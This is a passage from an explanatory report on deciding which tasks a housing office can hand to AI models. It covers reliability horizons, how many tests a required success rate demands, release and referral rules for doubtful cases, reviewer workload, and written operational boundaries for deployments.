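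Breaking a task into shorter pieces may improve reliability less than expected. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 METR tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with length. Difficulty for the AI hardly changed across tasks that take a person between about 2 and 30 minutes. Outside that range, it rose with length much as METR assumes. Cutting a half-hour task to three minutes may therefore improve reliability only a little, while cutting a five-hour task to half an hour should improve it a lot.

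### From a 50% horizon to a 99% one

It would be useful to work out a 99% horizon from the 50% one. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple way to do it. Suppose an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, counted in the time a human would need. Its success rate then declines like a radioactive substance, with the 50% horizon as its half-life. If *T*₅₀ is that horizon, the chance of completing a task of length *t* is

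$$S(t) = 2^{-t/T_{50}},$$

and the longest task it can complete with probability *p* is

$$T_p = T_{50} \times \frac{\ln p}{\ln 0.5}.$$

This makes the 80% horizon about a third of the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon about a seventh, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. Each further nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, divides the length by ten. The model fitted METR's data reasonably well, and it had the appealing explanation that a long task is a chain of small ones and the agents recovered poorly from mistakes.

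Ord changed his mind in February 2026. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, credits an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who fitted a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution. It adds one number, *k*, for how the risk of failure changes during a task:

$$S(t) = 2^{-(t/T_{50})^k}.$$

When *k* = 1, this is the half-life model. When *k* is below 1, the risk of failure is highest at the start and falls as the task goes on. Hamilton found values below 1 for every AI model, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for humans. So agents do better than the half-life model predicts on tasks longer than their 50% horizon and worse on shorter ones, which are the tasks that anyone who needs high reliability has to use.

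For an agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours, the two curves give these lengths:

| Required success rate | Constant risk (*k* = 1) | Falling risk (*k* = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3 hours 52 minutes | 1 hour 49 minutes |
| 90% | 1 hour 49 minutes | 31 minutes |
| 99% | 10 minutes | 37 seconds |
| 99.9% | 1 minute | under 1 second |

Claude Opus 4.6's measured 80% horizon is shorter than either curve predicts. Ord noticed a similar mismatch for Opus 4.5 and couldn't explain it.

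METR's own curve, the log-logistic, is a third option. Hamilton found that it fits slightly better than the Weibull. The two curves are similar in the middle, where most of the data are, but differ at the ends. The Weibull's 99% horizon is a twentieth as long as the log-logistic's, for example thirty seconds instead of ten minutes, and the data aren't enough to tell which is right. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull because he finds it more plausible before considering the data, but his main conclusion is that 99% horizons are very uncertain.

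The falling risk might come from the mixture of tasks. Ord pointed out in his first paper that if some tasks are riskier per minute than others, the average risk will appear to fall even when the risk within each task is constant, because the agent fails the risky ones early. METR's results for GPT-5, with a third of tasks always solved and a third never solved, suggest that tasks of the same length do vary a lot in difficulty. If that is the explanation, an office that keeps only the easier kinds of task could do much better than the table predicts. It would have to test the agent on those tasks to confirm this, because the average curve doesn't show how the agent performs on them.

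Waiting for a better model is an option, but the wait is hard to estimate. In Ord's first model, with horizons doubling every seven months, agents reach 99% success at a given task length about four years after they reach 50%. METR's newer estimate for models since 2024 is a doubling every 89 days, which shortens the wait to about 18 months. With *k* = 0.6, the wait at that faster rate is two and a half years.

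METR doesn't report 99% horizons because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty ones could ruin the result. In a set of 228 tasks, three broken ones would make a perfect agent look less than 99% reliable.

### How many tests a required rate calls for

The office has a similar problem on a smaller scale. Before relying on a model, it has to show that the failure rate is low enough, and a run of correct answers is only partial evidence of that. If the true failure rate is *f*, the chance of *n* correct answers in a row is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest failure rate that would still produce such a clean run one time in twenty:

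$$f = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

Under the rule of three, after 100 tests without an error, the office can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3%. For the 43 immigration cases that models answered without a mistake, the rule gives a limit of about 7%. Slightly more cautious methods give a higher limit, such as the 8% that Simpson and colleagues report.

A task that tolerates more failures needs far fewer tests. A failure rate of 25% is acceptable for sorting, and 11 tests without a failure are enough to show that the system meets it. For eligibility, the acceptable rate is only about 0.8%, and showing that takes about 360 tests without a failure. An officer has to work out the right answer for every test case, so more tests also mean more work for officers.

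| Job | Required success rate | Clean tests needed | Staff time to prepare answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting letters | 75% | 11 | 22 minutes |
| Eligibility, with the five-minute check | 94.2% | 51 | 17 hours |
| Eligibility, unchecked | 99.2% | 361 | 120 hours |
| Eligibility, with errors costing ten times as much | 99.92% | about 3,600 | 1,200 hours |

The second row leaves out the work of testing the check. The 94.2% holds only if the check catches nine errors in ten, and the office would have to confirm that, for example by adding known mistakes to the officers' pile. To be 95% sure that the check catches at least nine in ten, the office would need to plant at least 29 mistakes, even if the officers caught them all.

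These are the smallest possible tests, and a model can fail one by bad luck. A sorter that is right 97% of the time, far better than it needs to be, has a 28% chance of making at least one mistake in 11 letters. If the office instead uses 18 letters and accepts up to one mistake, the evidence is just as strong and the same sorter passes 90% of the time.

The problem is worse for eligibility. A model that is right 99.5% of the time meets the requirement, but it would get through 361 cases without an error only about one time in six. A model would need to be right about 99.97% of the time to pass nine times out of ten. When the requirement is strict, the office needs either a much larger test or a model much more accurate than the job requires.

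The rule assumes that the test cases are a random sample of the real ones. Testing on eleven neatly typed letters gives little evidence about handwritten ones. The rule also assumes that the system stays the same, so the office has to repeat the test whenever the vendor changes the model. This is a much greater burden when the test takes three weeks than when it takes 22 minutes. The same statistics can also be used to certify a rule for deciding which answers a model may release without review.

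Testing is not a practical way to demonstrate very low failure rates. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by NASA researchers Ricky Butler and George Finelli, made this case for software on which lives depend. Aircraft engineers commonly aim for no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. By the rule of three, demonstrating that takes three billion hours of running without a failure, or about 340,000 years. With 10,000 copies running side by side, it would still take 34 years.

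Butler and Finelli also considered a popular shortcut, in which separate teams write several versions of a program and the versions vote. If two versions each fail once in 10,000 runs and fail independently, both fail together only once in 100 million. But the engineers would have to show the failures are independent, and joint failures are so rare that testing can't reveal whether they happen once in 100 million runs or once in a million. Butler and Finelli add that experiments with such programs gave reason to doubt independence. The office would have the same problem if it used a second language model to check the first. Two models that misread the same clause would agree, and the share of errors caught, *d*, would be lower than a calculation from their separate accuracies would give.

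A housing office doesn't need the reliability required of aircraft. But Rabanser and colleagues set a success rate of 99.9% to 99.999% for unsupervised, high-stakes work, and showing that a system meets it would take between 3,000 and 300,000 tests without a failure. Even at 99.999%, a service with a million users a day would fail ten of them daily. Engineers who need more assurance than testing can give have to rely on understanding how the system works. For instance, they may prove that a program meets its specification, which nobody can yet do for the output of a large language model.

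### Low stakes and ongoing correction

Testing before use matters less if the office can keep correcting the system afterwards. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, makes the general argument in *Low-stakes alignment* (2021). He calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions, so that only average behaviour matters, over a period that is long compared with the time it takes to collect new data and retrain the system. The system can then mishandle a new kind of case with little harm, because people see the bad results and train it on them, and it improves before the damage adds up. Nobody has to guarantee in advance that it will behave well in every new situation.

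Suppose an update raises the error rate of the housing office's model overnight from 3% to 30%, and the office takes a week to notice. If the model writes a thousand letters in that time, the extra mistakes require 27 hours of rework, which is annoying but manageable. If it makes a thousand eligibility decisions, they require 10,800 hours, more than five years of one officer's work. The low-stakes condition therefore depends on how quickly the office notices a problem as well as on how much harm each error does. The model's speed also matters, because a model that makes decisions a hundred times faster than an officer can do a hundred times the damage before anyone steps in.

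Correction also needs feedback that identifies the bad decisions. Christiano's argument is consistent with this. He uses the low-stakes case to set aside the problem of making sure a system never fails badly, which leaves the problem of giving it a good objective. Wrongful refusals of housing would fit his argument poorly even if each one did little harm, because so few of them are discovered.

Another objection is that a mostly low-stakes job can still include a few decisions that matter a great deal. Most letters to the housing office can wait a day. But suppose one in a hundred is an appeal with a legal deadline, and sending it to the wrong desk causes the same loss as a wrongful refusal, 2,400 minutes. If the model is as likely to missort an appeal as any other letter, the average loss per error rises from 6 minutes to about 30, and the required success rate for sorting rises from 75%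 to 94%.

Such a job doesn't meet Christiano's definition, but the office may not know this. Eleven letters picked at random have a 90% chance of including no appeal, so the model could pass its test without handling one. Ongoing correction might not reveal the problem either until a tenant has missed a deadline.

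## Choosing the tasks, and the cases within a task

To answer a tenant's letter, a housing officer identifies the sender, works out what they are asking for, looks for a legal deadline, drafts a reply, fills in the amounts and signs. An error does little harm in some of these steps and a great deal in others, so the housing office has to judge each step separately, instead of treating the reply as one task, before it decides what to give a model.

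### From a job to an approved task

Rama Ramakrishnan of MIT sets out an order of work in MIT Sloan Management Review's *A Practical Guide to Gaining Value From LLMs*. A company splits a process into tasks, tests each task against a cost equation, and runs a pilot for those that pass. Romero (2026), in *Generative AI Cost Equation*, credits the equation to George Westerman, also of MIT. With every term a cost, a task passes if

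$$\text{use} + \text{adaptation} + \text{detecting and fixing errors} < \text{manual process}.$$

A break-even success rate leaves out the time it takes to adapt a model to a task. On the earlier figures, a model that sorts a thousand letters a week saves the office about 29 hours a week. If setting it up takes 300 hours, the office recovers them in about ten weeks. But if the office also gets 50 letters a year about inheriting a tenancy, and a model could save 20 minutes on each, the saving is only about 17 hours a year, which hardly justifies weeks of preparation.

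The equation, as Romero states it, also omits the harm from undetected errors. It counts only the cost of detecting and fixing errors, so wrongful refusals of housing that stay hidden would add nothing to the calculated cost of automation. The office should add this harm as a further cost.

Practitioners tend to favour small tasks. In IT Brew's *How to keep an agent focused (and why that's important)*, the analyst Michael Ni warns that an agent told to minimise handling time in a call centre may rush customers off the phone. He would give it one decision, such as whether a customer who seems likely to leave qualifies for one of three approved offers. Identifying the caller needs no AI, because ordinary code does it the same way every time. The housing office could likewise use ordinary code to identify tenants.

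However, splitting a job into smaller steps can mean more checking. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) models a worker who can check every step or let the AI run through several and check only the last output. Suppose a letter takes three steps, the model gets each one right 90% of the time, every check takes two minutes, and the worker repeats whatever fails. Checking each step takes an average of 3 × 2/0.9, or 6.7 minutes, while checking only the finished letter takes 2/0.9³, or 2.7 minutes. If the model gets each step right only half the time, checking each step takes 12 minutes and checking only the letter takes 16. The calculation assumes that the final check reveals early mistakes, but if the model opened the wrong tenant's file, the letter may still read perfectly.

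The next step is a pilot. In MIT's *Generating opportunities with generative AI*, Ramakrishnan advised companies in 2023 to treat it as an experiment and not as a normal IT project. For the housing office, that would mean deciding beforehand which result would make it stop, and running the model on real letters while clerks keep sorting them by hand, so that no tenant suffers from a mistake and every letter has a human answer for comparison. Whoever approves the task can then compare the measured success rate with the required one. A task that fails may pass later, and in an MIT Sloan article Ramakrishnan recommends retesting such tasks periodically as models improve and adoption gets cheaper.

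### The consultant experiment

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua et al., 2026) is the best-known evidence against skipping the pilot and letting experienced staff decide where the model helps. The experiment used GPT-4 in 2023, when it was the strongest model available, so the results are weak evidence of what AI can do now. They are better evidence of how skilled people use a model whose limits they can't see.

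The participants were 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, about 7% of the firm's consultants at that level. Each first did a task without AI to establish a baseline. The researchers then randomly assigned them to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and some training in prompting it.

About half the consultants developed a new shoe through 18 small tasks, such as proposing ideas, segmenting the market and drafting a press release. Pretests had shown that GPT-4 could do these well. The consultants with AI completed 12.2% more of the tasks and worked 25.1% faster. Human graders who didn't know who had used AI scored their work about 32% higher.

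The other half had to tell a chief executive which of a company's brands had the most potential for growth. They received a spreadsheet that looked complete and interview notes with details that changed the answer. The researchers designed the case so that GPT-4 would get it wrong if a consultant simply pasted in the materials.

| Group | Correct recommendation | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 84.5% | 38 minutes |
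| GPT-4 | 70.6% | 31 minutes |
| GPT-4 with training | 60.0% | 26 minutes |

Training appears to have made matters worse, though the gap between the two AI groups is only weakly significant. It may have encouraged people to trust the tool, since the trained group also spent the least time. Graders who didn't know the right answer found recommendations written with AI more coherent, even when they were wrong. A manager who judged the consultants' work by how well it read would have been more likely to accept the errors.

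The experiment included only one task outside GPT-4's abilities, and the researchers chose it because the model failed at it. The experiment therefore can't show how common such tasks are, and current models might well solve this one. It does show that many consultants who used the model repeated its error, which most of their colleagues avoided by working without it.

### Whether people can tell what a model can do

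Later studies suggest that experience helps people less than one might hope. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), participants saw how an AI did on grammar, travel and image questions. They revised their estimates of its accuracy in the right direction, but only about half as far as Bayes' rule, the standard formula for learning from evidence, prescribes. Participants who thought the AI was more accurate handed over more decisions to it.

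In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 Americans ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams. One, three or five attempts failed, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, with a reward of 50 cents if it succeeded. The average bid was 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five.

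Someone who expected the observed success rate to continue would have bid 45, 35 and 25 cents, a drop of 20 cents, but the actual bids fell by 6. Participants had to write their own prompts, so doubts about their own skill may explain part of the difference, but the pattern resembles the slow updating in the other study. To the researchers' surprise, it made no significant difference whether the errors fell on easy or hard diagrams. People who expect an AI to find the same things hard as they do should have been more alarmed by errors on easy diagrams.

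People are also poor at overruling a model. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) gave participants questions from the American law school admission test, along with answers from a model that was right 60% of the time. With the best form of support, an explanation written by a language model, participants accepted 89.2% of the correct answers and corrected 47.5% of the wrong ones, which brought their accuracy to 72.5%. They did better than the model alone but missed more than half of its errors, even though their only task was to judge its answers. By contrast, the earlier calculation for a five-minute eligibility check assumed that officers catch nine errors in ten.

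Access to a model may make people less willing to admit doubt. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), participants answered six difficult film questions that the researchers had chosen because a language model was likely to invent answers to them. People who could consult the model were less willing to admit that they didn't know, even when its advice was wrong and they had an incentive to be accurate. Similarly, an officer with access to a model might not admit to being unsure about an unclear rule, and so might not ask a colleague about it as they otherwise would have.

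*The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) argues that such misjudgments can persist through repeated use, because a model's true capability is difficult to learn from ordinary feedback. The underlying problem, described in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), is that a model can be very good on average and still hard to use well if nobody can infer where it is reliable. An organisation therefore has good reason to set a task's limits from measured results rather than leave them to each employee's impression.

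### When checking costs more than producing

Suppose the model is cheap and the pilot goes well. The cost of checking can still rule a task out. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, build an economic theory around this point. In their model it is profitable to automate a task if the AI's cost is below the human wage, and affordable to verify it if the cost of checking is below the most anyone would pay for the assurance. They write the cost of verifying as

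$$c_H = \frac{w\,t}{S},$$

where *t* is the time until the truth about an answer comes out, *S* is the checker's experience and *w* is the checker's wage. A programmer learns of some mistakes within milliseconds, when the code fails to compile. An investor may wait years to learn whether a start-up was a good choice. Experience shortens the check, but experienced people also earn more, and if wages rise faster than speed, an expert check costs more than a novice's.

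The two conditions divide work into four zones. The names below are theirs and the examples come from the housing office.

| | Affordable to verify | Too expensive to verify |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | Safe Industrial Zone: sorting letters | Runaway Risk Zone: eligibility decisions, if checking one takes as long as making it |
| **Hard to automate** | Human Artisan Zone: repairing a boiler | Pure Tacit Zone: judging which of two families is at greater risk |

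Task scoping means staying in the top left cell. Catalini and colleagues expect competition to push firms into the top right one, because computing power makes automation steadily cheaper while human attention stays scarce. They measure the danger by a *measurability gap*, the share of tasks that AI can do cheaply minus the share that people can afford to verify. This gap can be zero even when AI would take over tasks that nobody can afford to check. If AI can do five of ten tasks cheaply and people can afford to verify five, but only two tasks are in both groups, the gap is zero and three of AI's five tasks would go unchecked. An office does better to decide which cell each task belongs in.

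The theory comes without data, and its formula fits some tasks poorly. For example, an officer can check an eligibility decision against the documents without waiting for any outcome. But the argument explains why early AI products clustered around chat, images and short pieces of code, where a user can judge the output in seconds.

An affordable check still has to happen, and whoever does the checking may have other priorities. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model a worker who decides how much to delegate and how hard to check. If the AI succeeds with probability *p*ₐ, the worker succeeds with probability *p*_w, and checking catches a share *φ* of the AI's errors, a delegated task succeeds with probability

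$$p_a + (1 - p_a)\,\phi\,p_w.$$

The worker weighs this against the effort that delegating saves. Because the benefit of delegating rises in proportion to how much the worker delegates, the best choice is always to delegate everything or nothing. Workers do everything by hand, delegate everything and check it, or delegate everything unchecked, and a tiny change in skill or in the AI can make them switch.

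A better AI can make the results worse. In the paper's example, a worker alone succeeds 75% of the time and the AI 65%, and the difference between success and failure is worth 14 points to the worker and 26 to the employer. Suppose the worker is bad at spotting errors, and doing the task by hand takes effort equivalent to one point. Delegating would save that point but lose the worker an expected 1.4 points through extra failures, so manual work is better. If the AI improves to 70%, the expected loss drops to 0.7 points, the worker delegates everything, and the success rate falls from 75% to 70%. The employer loses 1.3 points through the extra failures and, by the paper's assumptions, gains only 0.3 from the effort saved. This happens because the worker has less at stake than the employer, not because the worker is lazy or misjudges the AI.

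Huang and colleagues show how real data could be used in the model, with records of a clinician who read 38 chest X-rays. Alone, the clinician took 172 seconds per case and matched the experts' findings in 44.7% of cases. The AI alone matched them in 36.8%. With the AI, the clinician took 117 seconds per case and matched the experts in 39.5%. The drop in the clinician's accuracy is only two cases, so the example is weak evidence, though it illustrates the method. It implies that the clinician caught only about 9% of the AI's errors.

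In the model, rewarding visible checking makes verified delegation more common. A housing office could count the time officers spend checking drafts as productive work instead of setting a target for letters sent. In the earlier example of the missing deadline, a skipped check harms the tenant rather than the officer, so the officer's own incentives do little to protect the tenant.

### Withholding doubtful cases

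An office can have a model answer some of the cases in a task and hand the rest to a person. Engineers call handing over a case *abstention*, and the share of cases the model answers is its *coverage*. If the model can identify doubtful cases, lower coverage means a lower error rate among its answers.

C. K. Chow, an engineer who worked on machines that read printed characters, derived the best rule for this in 1957 and analysed the trade-off more fully in 1970. Let *r* be the chance that the answer to a particular case is wrong, and measure the cost of a referral, *R*, and of an error, *E*, relative to a correct answer. The system should withhold its answer whenever

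$$r > \frac{R}{E}.$$

In the eligibility example, a correct answer saves 20 minutes and a wrong one loses 2,400. A referral is therefore 20 minutes worse than a correct answer, and an error is 2,420 minutes worse. The model should withhold any answer with more than a 0.83% chance (20/2,420) of being wrong. This is the same required success rate of about 99.2%, applied to each case instead of to the average.

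The difference can rescue a task that fails as a whole. Suppose the 97% model sorts a thousand applications into three groups by how sure it is:

| Group | Applications | Errors | Hours gained or lost by releasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 600 | 1 | +160 |
| Less sure | 300 | 9 | −263 |
| Doubtful | 100 | 20 | −773 |

The office loses about 877 hours if it releases everything. If it releases only the confident group, it gains 160 hours, and officers decide the other 400 applications as before.

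These invented numbers assume that the model's confidence scores predict its failures quite well. Chow's rule requires accurate probabilities, and *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) finds that models are overconfident about which tasks they can solve, and remain so as they work through tasks with several steps. An office can correct for simple overconfidence by raising the threshold, for example if answers marked 99% certain are right 95% of the time. But a score that is equally high for right and wrong answers is no use, because the error rate is then the same at every level of coverage. In the 2025 study, models that performed better on the tasks usually weren't better at predicting which ones they would get right. Rabanser and colleagues also found that confidence signals in agents were weak.

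A score from a separate checking model may do better, but the office needs evidence before it relies on one.

### Approving a release rule from a pilot

*Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (Cho and Sun, 2026) provides a way to get that evidence. Its method applies to systems in which one model, the generator, proposes an answer and another, the verifier, scores it between 0 and 1 and gives feedback. If the score is too low, the generator tries again. The method treats both models as black boxes and does not assume that a high score means a correct answer.

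1. The organisation lists the release rules it would consider. Each rule has a minimum score and a maximum number of rounds. It releases the first answer that reaches the score within the limit, and sends the task to an expert if none does. In the case study, minimum scores of 0.90, 0.95 and 1.00 and limits of one to ten rounds give 30 rules. The organisation also sets the highest error rate it will tolerate among released answers, here 5%, and the risk it will take of approving a rule that exceeds it, here 10%.
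2. It runs a pilot. For each task, the system picks one of the minimum scores at random and works until an answer reaches it or the rounds run out. An expert marks each answer that gets through as right or wrong. A single mark informs several rules, because an answer that first passes in round four is the one that every rule with the same score and a limit of at least four would have released.
3. It tests each rule. If experts marked *n* of the answers a rule would have released and found *b* errors, the test asks how likely so few errors would be if the true error rate were exactly at the tolerance *α*:

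$$P = \sum_{i=0}^{b} \binom{n}{i} \alpha^i (1-\alpha)^{n-i}.$$

4. It allows for the number of tests. With 30 rules, a bad one could pass by luck, so the method demands stronger evidence from each. In the case study, a rule that allows all ten rounds is sure to pass if *P* is at most 1.1%. That takes 88 marked answers without an error, or 128 with one.
5. Among the approved rules, it picks the one that appears to release the most answers. If no rule passes, experts continue to handle everything.

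With no errors, the formula in step 3 reduces to (1 − *α*)ⁿ, the calculation behind the 3/*n* rule. Cho and Sun prove that the whole procedure's guarantee holds for any generator and verifier, as long as the pilot tasks are independent samples of the real ones and the system doesn't change afterwards.

The case study uses 8,495 questions about company financial reports, which require looking up figures in tables and calculating with them. It reserves 1,000 questions for testing the approved rules. The generator, GPT-5.4 mini, was right 53.6% of the time in the first round and 88.7% by the tenth, so releasing every answer would still have meant an error rate above 11%. Even when the system released only answers that followed five consecutive verifier scores of at least 0.95, it got 5.72% wrong.

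With the new method, the average share of questions the AI handled rose from 2.50% after 1,000 expert evaluations to 24.17% after 5,000, and about 1.2% of the released answers were wrong. Almost all the automation came from one rule, which allowed ten rounds, required a perfect score, and released answers to 25% of the test questions. Cho and Sun repeated the calibration 30 times at each budget, and approved that rule in 3 runs with 1,000 evaluations and in 29 runs with 5,000. The averages therefore mostly reflect how often the rule was approved, and an organisation that calibrates once will most likely automate either a quarter of the work or none of it.

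The 1.2% error rate is also uncertain, because it comes from only three wrong answers among 250 questions, a quarter of the 1,000. The true rate could plausibly be as high as 3%, which would still meet the tolerance.

Most of the 5,000 evaluations went to answers that the successful rule, which required a perfect score, would have rejected. The looser minimum scores let through far more answers, so by the rates in the test, at most about one evaluation in eight concerned the strict rule. If the organisation had committed to a perfect score from the start, a few hundred evaluations would probably have been enough. It would have had to run the AI on more questions, but that is cheap, since Cho and Sun paid about $317 to generate all their data. An office could use a small pilot to find a promising rule, then test only that rule on fresh cases.

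Harder tasks need more evidence before a rule can be approved. On 1,676 questions that took several steps of reasoning, Cho and Sun approved no rule in any of the 30 runs at the 5% tolerance, even with 800 evaluations. The strict rule had an observed error rate of only 1.48%, but too few of the evaluations concerned it. By a rough estimate, about 80 did, and the rule needed 88 even with no errors. When they raised the tolerance to 10%, they approved it in 22 of 30 runs.

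The number of evaluations needed grows with the inverse square of the *quality margin*, the distance between the system's true error rate and the tolerance. In simulations, a margin of five percentage points required 600 evaluations, and a margin of one point required 16,300. Cho and Sun prove that no procedure can improve on this rate, however many times it runs the AI. A better model therefore saves expert time before deployment as well as afterwards.

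Whether the exercise is worthwhile depends on volume. If marking an answer takes as long as producing one, an organisation recovers the time spent on 5,000 evaluations only after 20,000 questions, because the rule releases one in four. A bank might reach that in a month. A housing office with a thousand applications a year would take 20 years, and the vendor would have replaced the model long before then.

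Two features of the study make real use look easier than it is. First, the labels came from the benchmark's grading program, which Cho and Sun revised and checked with AI assistance, examining unclear cases themselves. A team of experts marking thousands of answers would have made mistakes and sometimes disagreed. Second, the guarantee applies to released answers on average, so the errors could all fall on one kind of case. A rule that is wrong for 1% of applicants overall could be wrong for a quarter of those who are self-employed, and the office would find out only if it tested that group separately.

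### When reliability drifts and reviewers fall behind

A release rule works only while the system stays as reliable as it was in the pilot and people can keep up with the cases referred to them. These conditions tend to fail together. If new benefit rules cause the model to make more errors, the office should refer more cases to officers who are already busy.

Wang and Rachev (2026), in *Operating Imperfect AI*, analyse the problem as a queue. Chow's rule treats the cost of a referral as fixed, but in an office with a set number of staff, every referral also delays the cases behind it. Their rule therefore refers a case when

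$$\text{expected cost of an AI error} \ge \text{cost of review} + \text{cost of the added delay}.$$

The last term grows with the backlog, so the best policy lets the AI decide riskier cases when the queue is long. When the AI becomes less reliable, the left side grows, and the policy refers more cases if we also assume that the added risk of errors outweighs the added pressure on the queue.

In a simulation of content moderation, a fixed threshold led to severe errors in about 41% of cases. A policy that adjusted to the queue cut this to 4.65%, and one that also responded to drift cut it to 2.54%. The simulation deserves little weight because it assumes reviewers never make mistakes and some of its figures are inconsistent. For example, the paper lists a total capacity of 7.5 tasks a minute for five reviewers who each handle 1.2, when the total should be 6.

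The paper's result about capacity is sturdier because it follows from arithmetic. If the cases that need human review for safety arrive faster on average than people can review them, no threshold will help. Either the queue grows without limit or the office lets unsafe cases through.

Suppose the housing office receives 1,000 applications a month, the model refers 400 to an officer, and the officer has 150 hours, enough to decide 450. Then the model drifts, and the number of applications that must be referred for safety rises to 600. The backlog grows by 150 a month. If the vendor takes three months to fix the problem, 450 households will be waiting. Once referrals return to 400, the officer can decide only 50 extra cases a month, so clearing the backlog takes another nine months.

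Officers under that kind of pressure are likely to skim, so the share of errors they catch would fall just as the number of errors rises. Wang and Rachev's advice to let riskier cases through would relieve them, but Cho and Sun's guarantee would no longer apply, because it holds only for the rule that the pilot approved. It would also make a family's chance of a careful decision depend on how busy the office was that month. That may be acceptable for sorting letters, but for eligibility decisions the office would do better to let the queue grow openly while it finds more staff.

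The office would first have to notice the drift. Wang and Rachev assume that the manager can see when the AI's reliability changes, but nobody at the office looks at the applications the model has decided alone. A regular audit could detect a change. If officers re-decide 60 of these applications each month, chosen at random, and the error rate has risen to 5%, they will find at least one error 95% of the time. Even at the original rate of one in 600, they would find one in about one month out of ten. The audit takes 20 hours a month, and an officer whose week is already full of referrals would have to make time for it.

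## Writing the boundary down

A pilot's results hold only for the task, the model and the working conditions the office tested. If nobody writes these down, the staff who inherit the system a year later can't tell whether they are still using it as tested. In some fields, the written boundary also determines which laws apply.

### What a usable specification contains

*Agentic Problem Frames* (Park, 2026) compares an AI agent without a specification to a well-educated recruit without a job description. It proposes a five-part form covering the agent's mission, the systems and people it deals with, its authority and limits, the information it needs, and the evidence that the work is done.

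One of Park's two worked examples is an agent that watches over industrial machines. It may stop a machine in an emergency, but it may not restart one without a manager's approval. An unnecessary stop costs some production, while an unsafe restart could injure someone, so the limit on the agent's actions follows the harm that an error would do. Park's form has no target for the error rate, however, and no line on who may change the specification. The housing office needs both. Its specification for sorting letters might look like this:

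| Part | Letter sorting |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Get each letter to the desk that should answer it |
| Inputs | Letters and emails in English, up to five pages. Nothing from a court, from a sender the office can't identify, or from a household that has had an adverse decision in the past 60 days |
| Output | One of four labels: repairs, rent, applications or "clerk". No summaries, urgency scores or comments on the tenant |
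| Actions | Place the letter in one queue. The system can't reply, delete anything or change a tenant's record |
| Users | Mail clerks and the staff of the three desks |
| Conditions | The model version that the office tested, and desks that open their letters within one working day |
| Acceptable error | At least 75% correct for typed letters and, separately, for handwritten ones |
| Outside the boundary | A clerk sorts the letter. If the vendor changes the model or an audit fails, clerks sort everything until the system passes a new test |
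| Changes | The mail supervisor may add a desk after a new test. Only the director, with legal advice, may change the rule on adverse decisions or allow a new use of the labels |

The 75% is the break-even rate from the earlier calculation, so each kind of letter must meet it separately. With a single figure for all letters, good results on typed ones could hide a failure on handwritten ones. To test the system, the office could sort 200 letters of each kind by hand, compare the system's results, and accept up to 39 system mistakes in each set. Passing would give 95% confidence that the true rate for that kind of letter is above 75%. A model that reads 85% of handwritten letters correctly would pass about 97% of the time.

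The rule on adverse decisions is meant to protect appeals. If a lost appeal takes up 2,400 minutes of staff time, the model would have to sort 99.92% of appeals correctly, and the office would need to see it sort about 3,600 without an error to show that it does. At ten appeals a week, that would take seven years. The office can't simply write "no appeals" in the specification, because the model would have to recognise an appeal to leave it alone. Instead, ordinary code looks up the sender, and a clerk sorts every letter from a recently refused household, whatever it is about. If the exclusions send 200 letters a week to a clerk, sorting them takes less than seven hours, and the model still saves about 23 hours on the other 800.

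The ban on urgency scores matters, even though the model could easily produce them, because once a score exists, somebody will use it to decide which tenant to help first. The office has never tested the model on that task. Scope creep, the gradual use of a system beyond what its owner approved, can begin this way.

*Constraint-Driven Context Engineering* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides the rules around an AI system into technical limits, laws, the organisation's own procedures, and professional norms. In the paper's three projects, in education, health care and finance, human experts could change only the organisation's own procedures. In one project, auditors reviewing a model's output found inconsistencies in their own assessment criteria and refined them. Three projects are a small sample, and the researchers acknowledge that professional norms also evolve, but the distinction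 suggests who should be allowed to change which parts of a written boundary. A supervisor can safely rename a queue, but nobody in the mail room should be able to edit a line that protects a legal right.

### The operational design domain

Engineers of self-driving vehicles already write boundaries of this kind. An *operational design domain*, or ODD, is the set of conditions under which they designed a driving system to work. The industry's standard definition, from the engineering association SAE, includes weather, geography, time of day, and the presence or absence of certain kinds of traffic and road. A shuttle's ODD might be the mapped roads of one campus, in daylight, without snow, at up to 25 miles an hour. Waymo's limits on freeway driving are another example.

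The domain also determines when the system must stop driving. At SAE's Level 3 of automation, the car signals a person to take over when it is about to leave its domain. At Level 4, it must bring itself to a safe stop without help. The equivalent in the letter sorter's specification is the rule for passing a letter to a clerk.

Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, proposes writing such domains for AI in general. The security company Trail of Bits published the paper, which appeared on a preprint server in June 2026. Khlaaf argues that a general-purpose model has too many conceivable uses for anyone to assess the risks of them all. Aviation regulators certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements, never "flying vehicles" in general. So an organisation should carry out a separate risk assessment for each intended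 use of a model.

Khlaaf describes a use under five headings:

- **Application** is the field of work, such as law, health or government.
- **Users and agents** are the people involved, including those whose data the system uses and anyone who checks its output.
- **Vector** is the part of the system where trouble can enter, from the training data to the user interface.
- **Protected characteristics** include age, disability, language and race.
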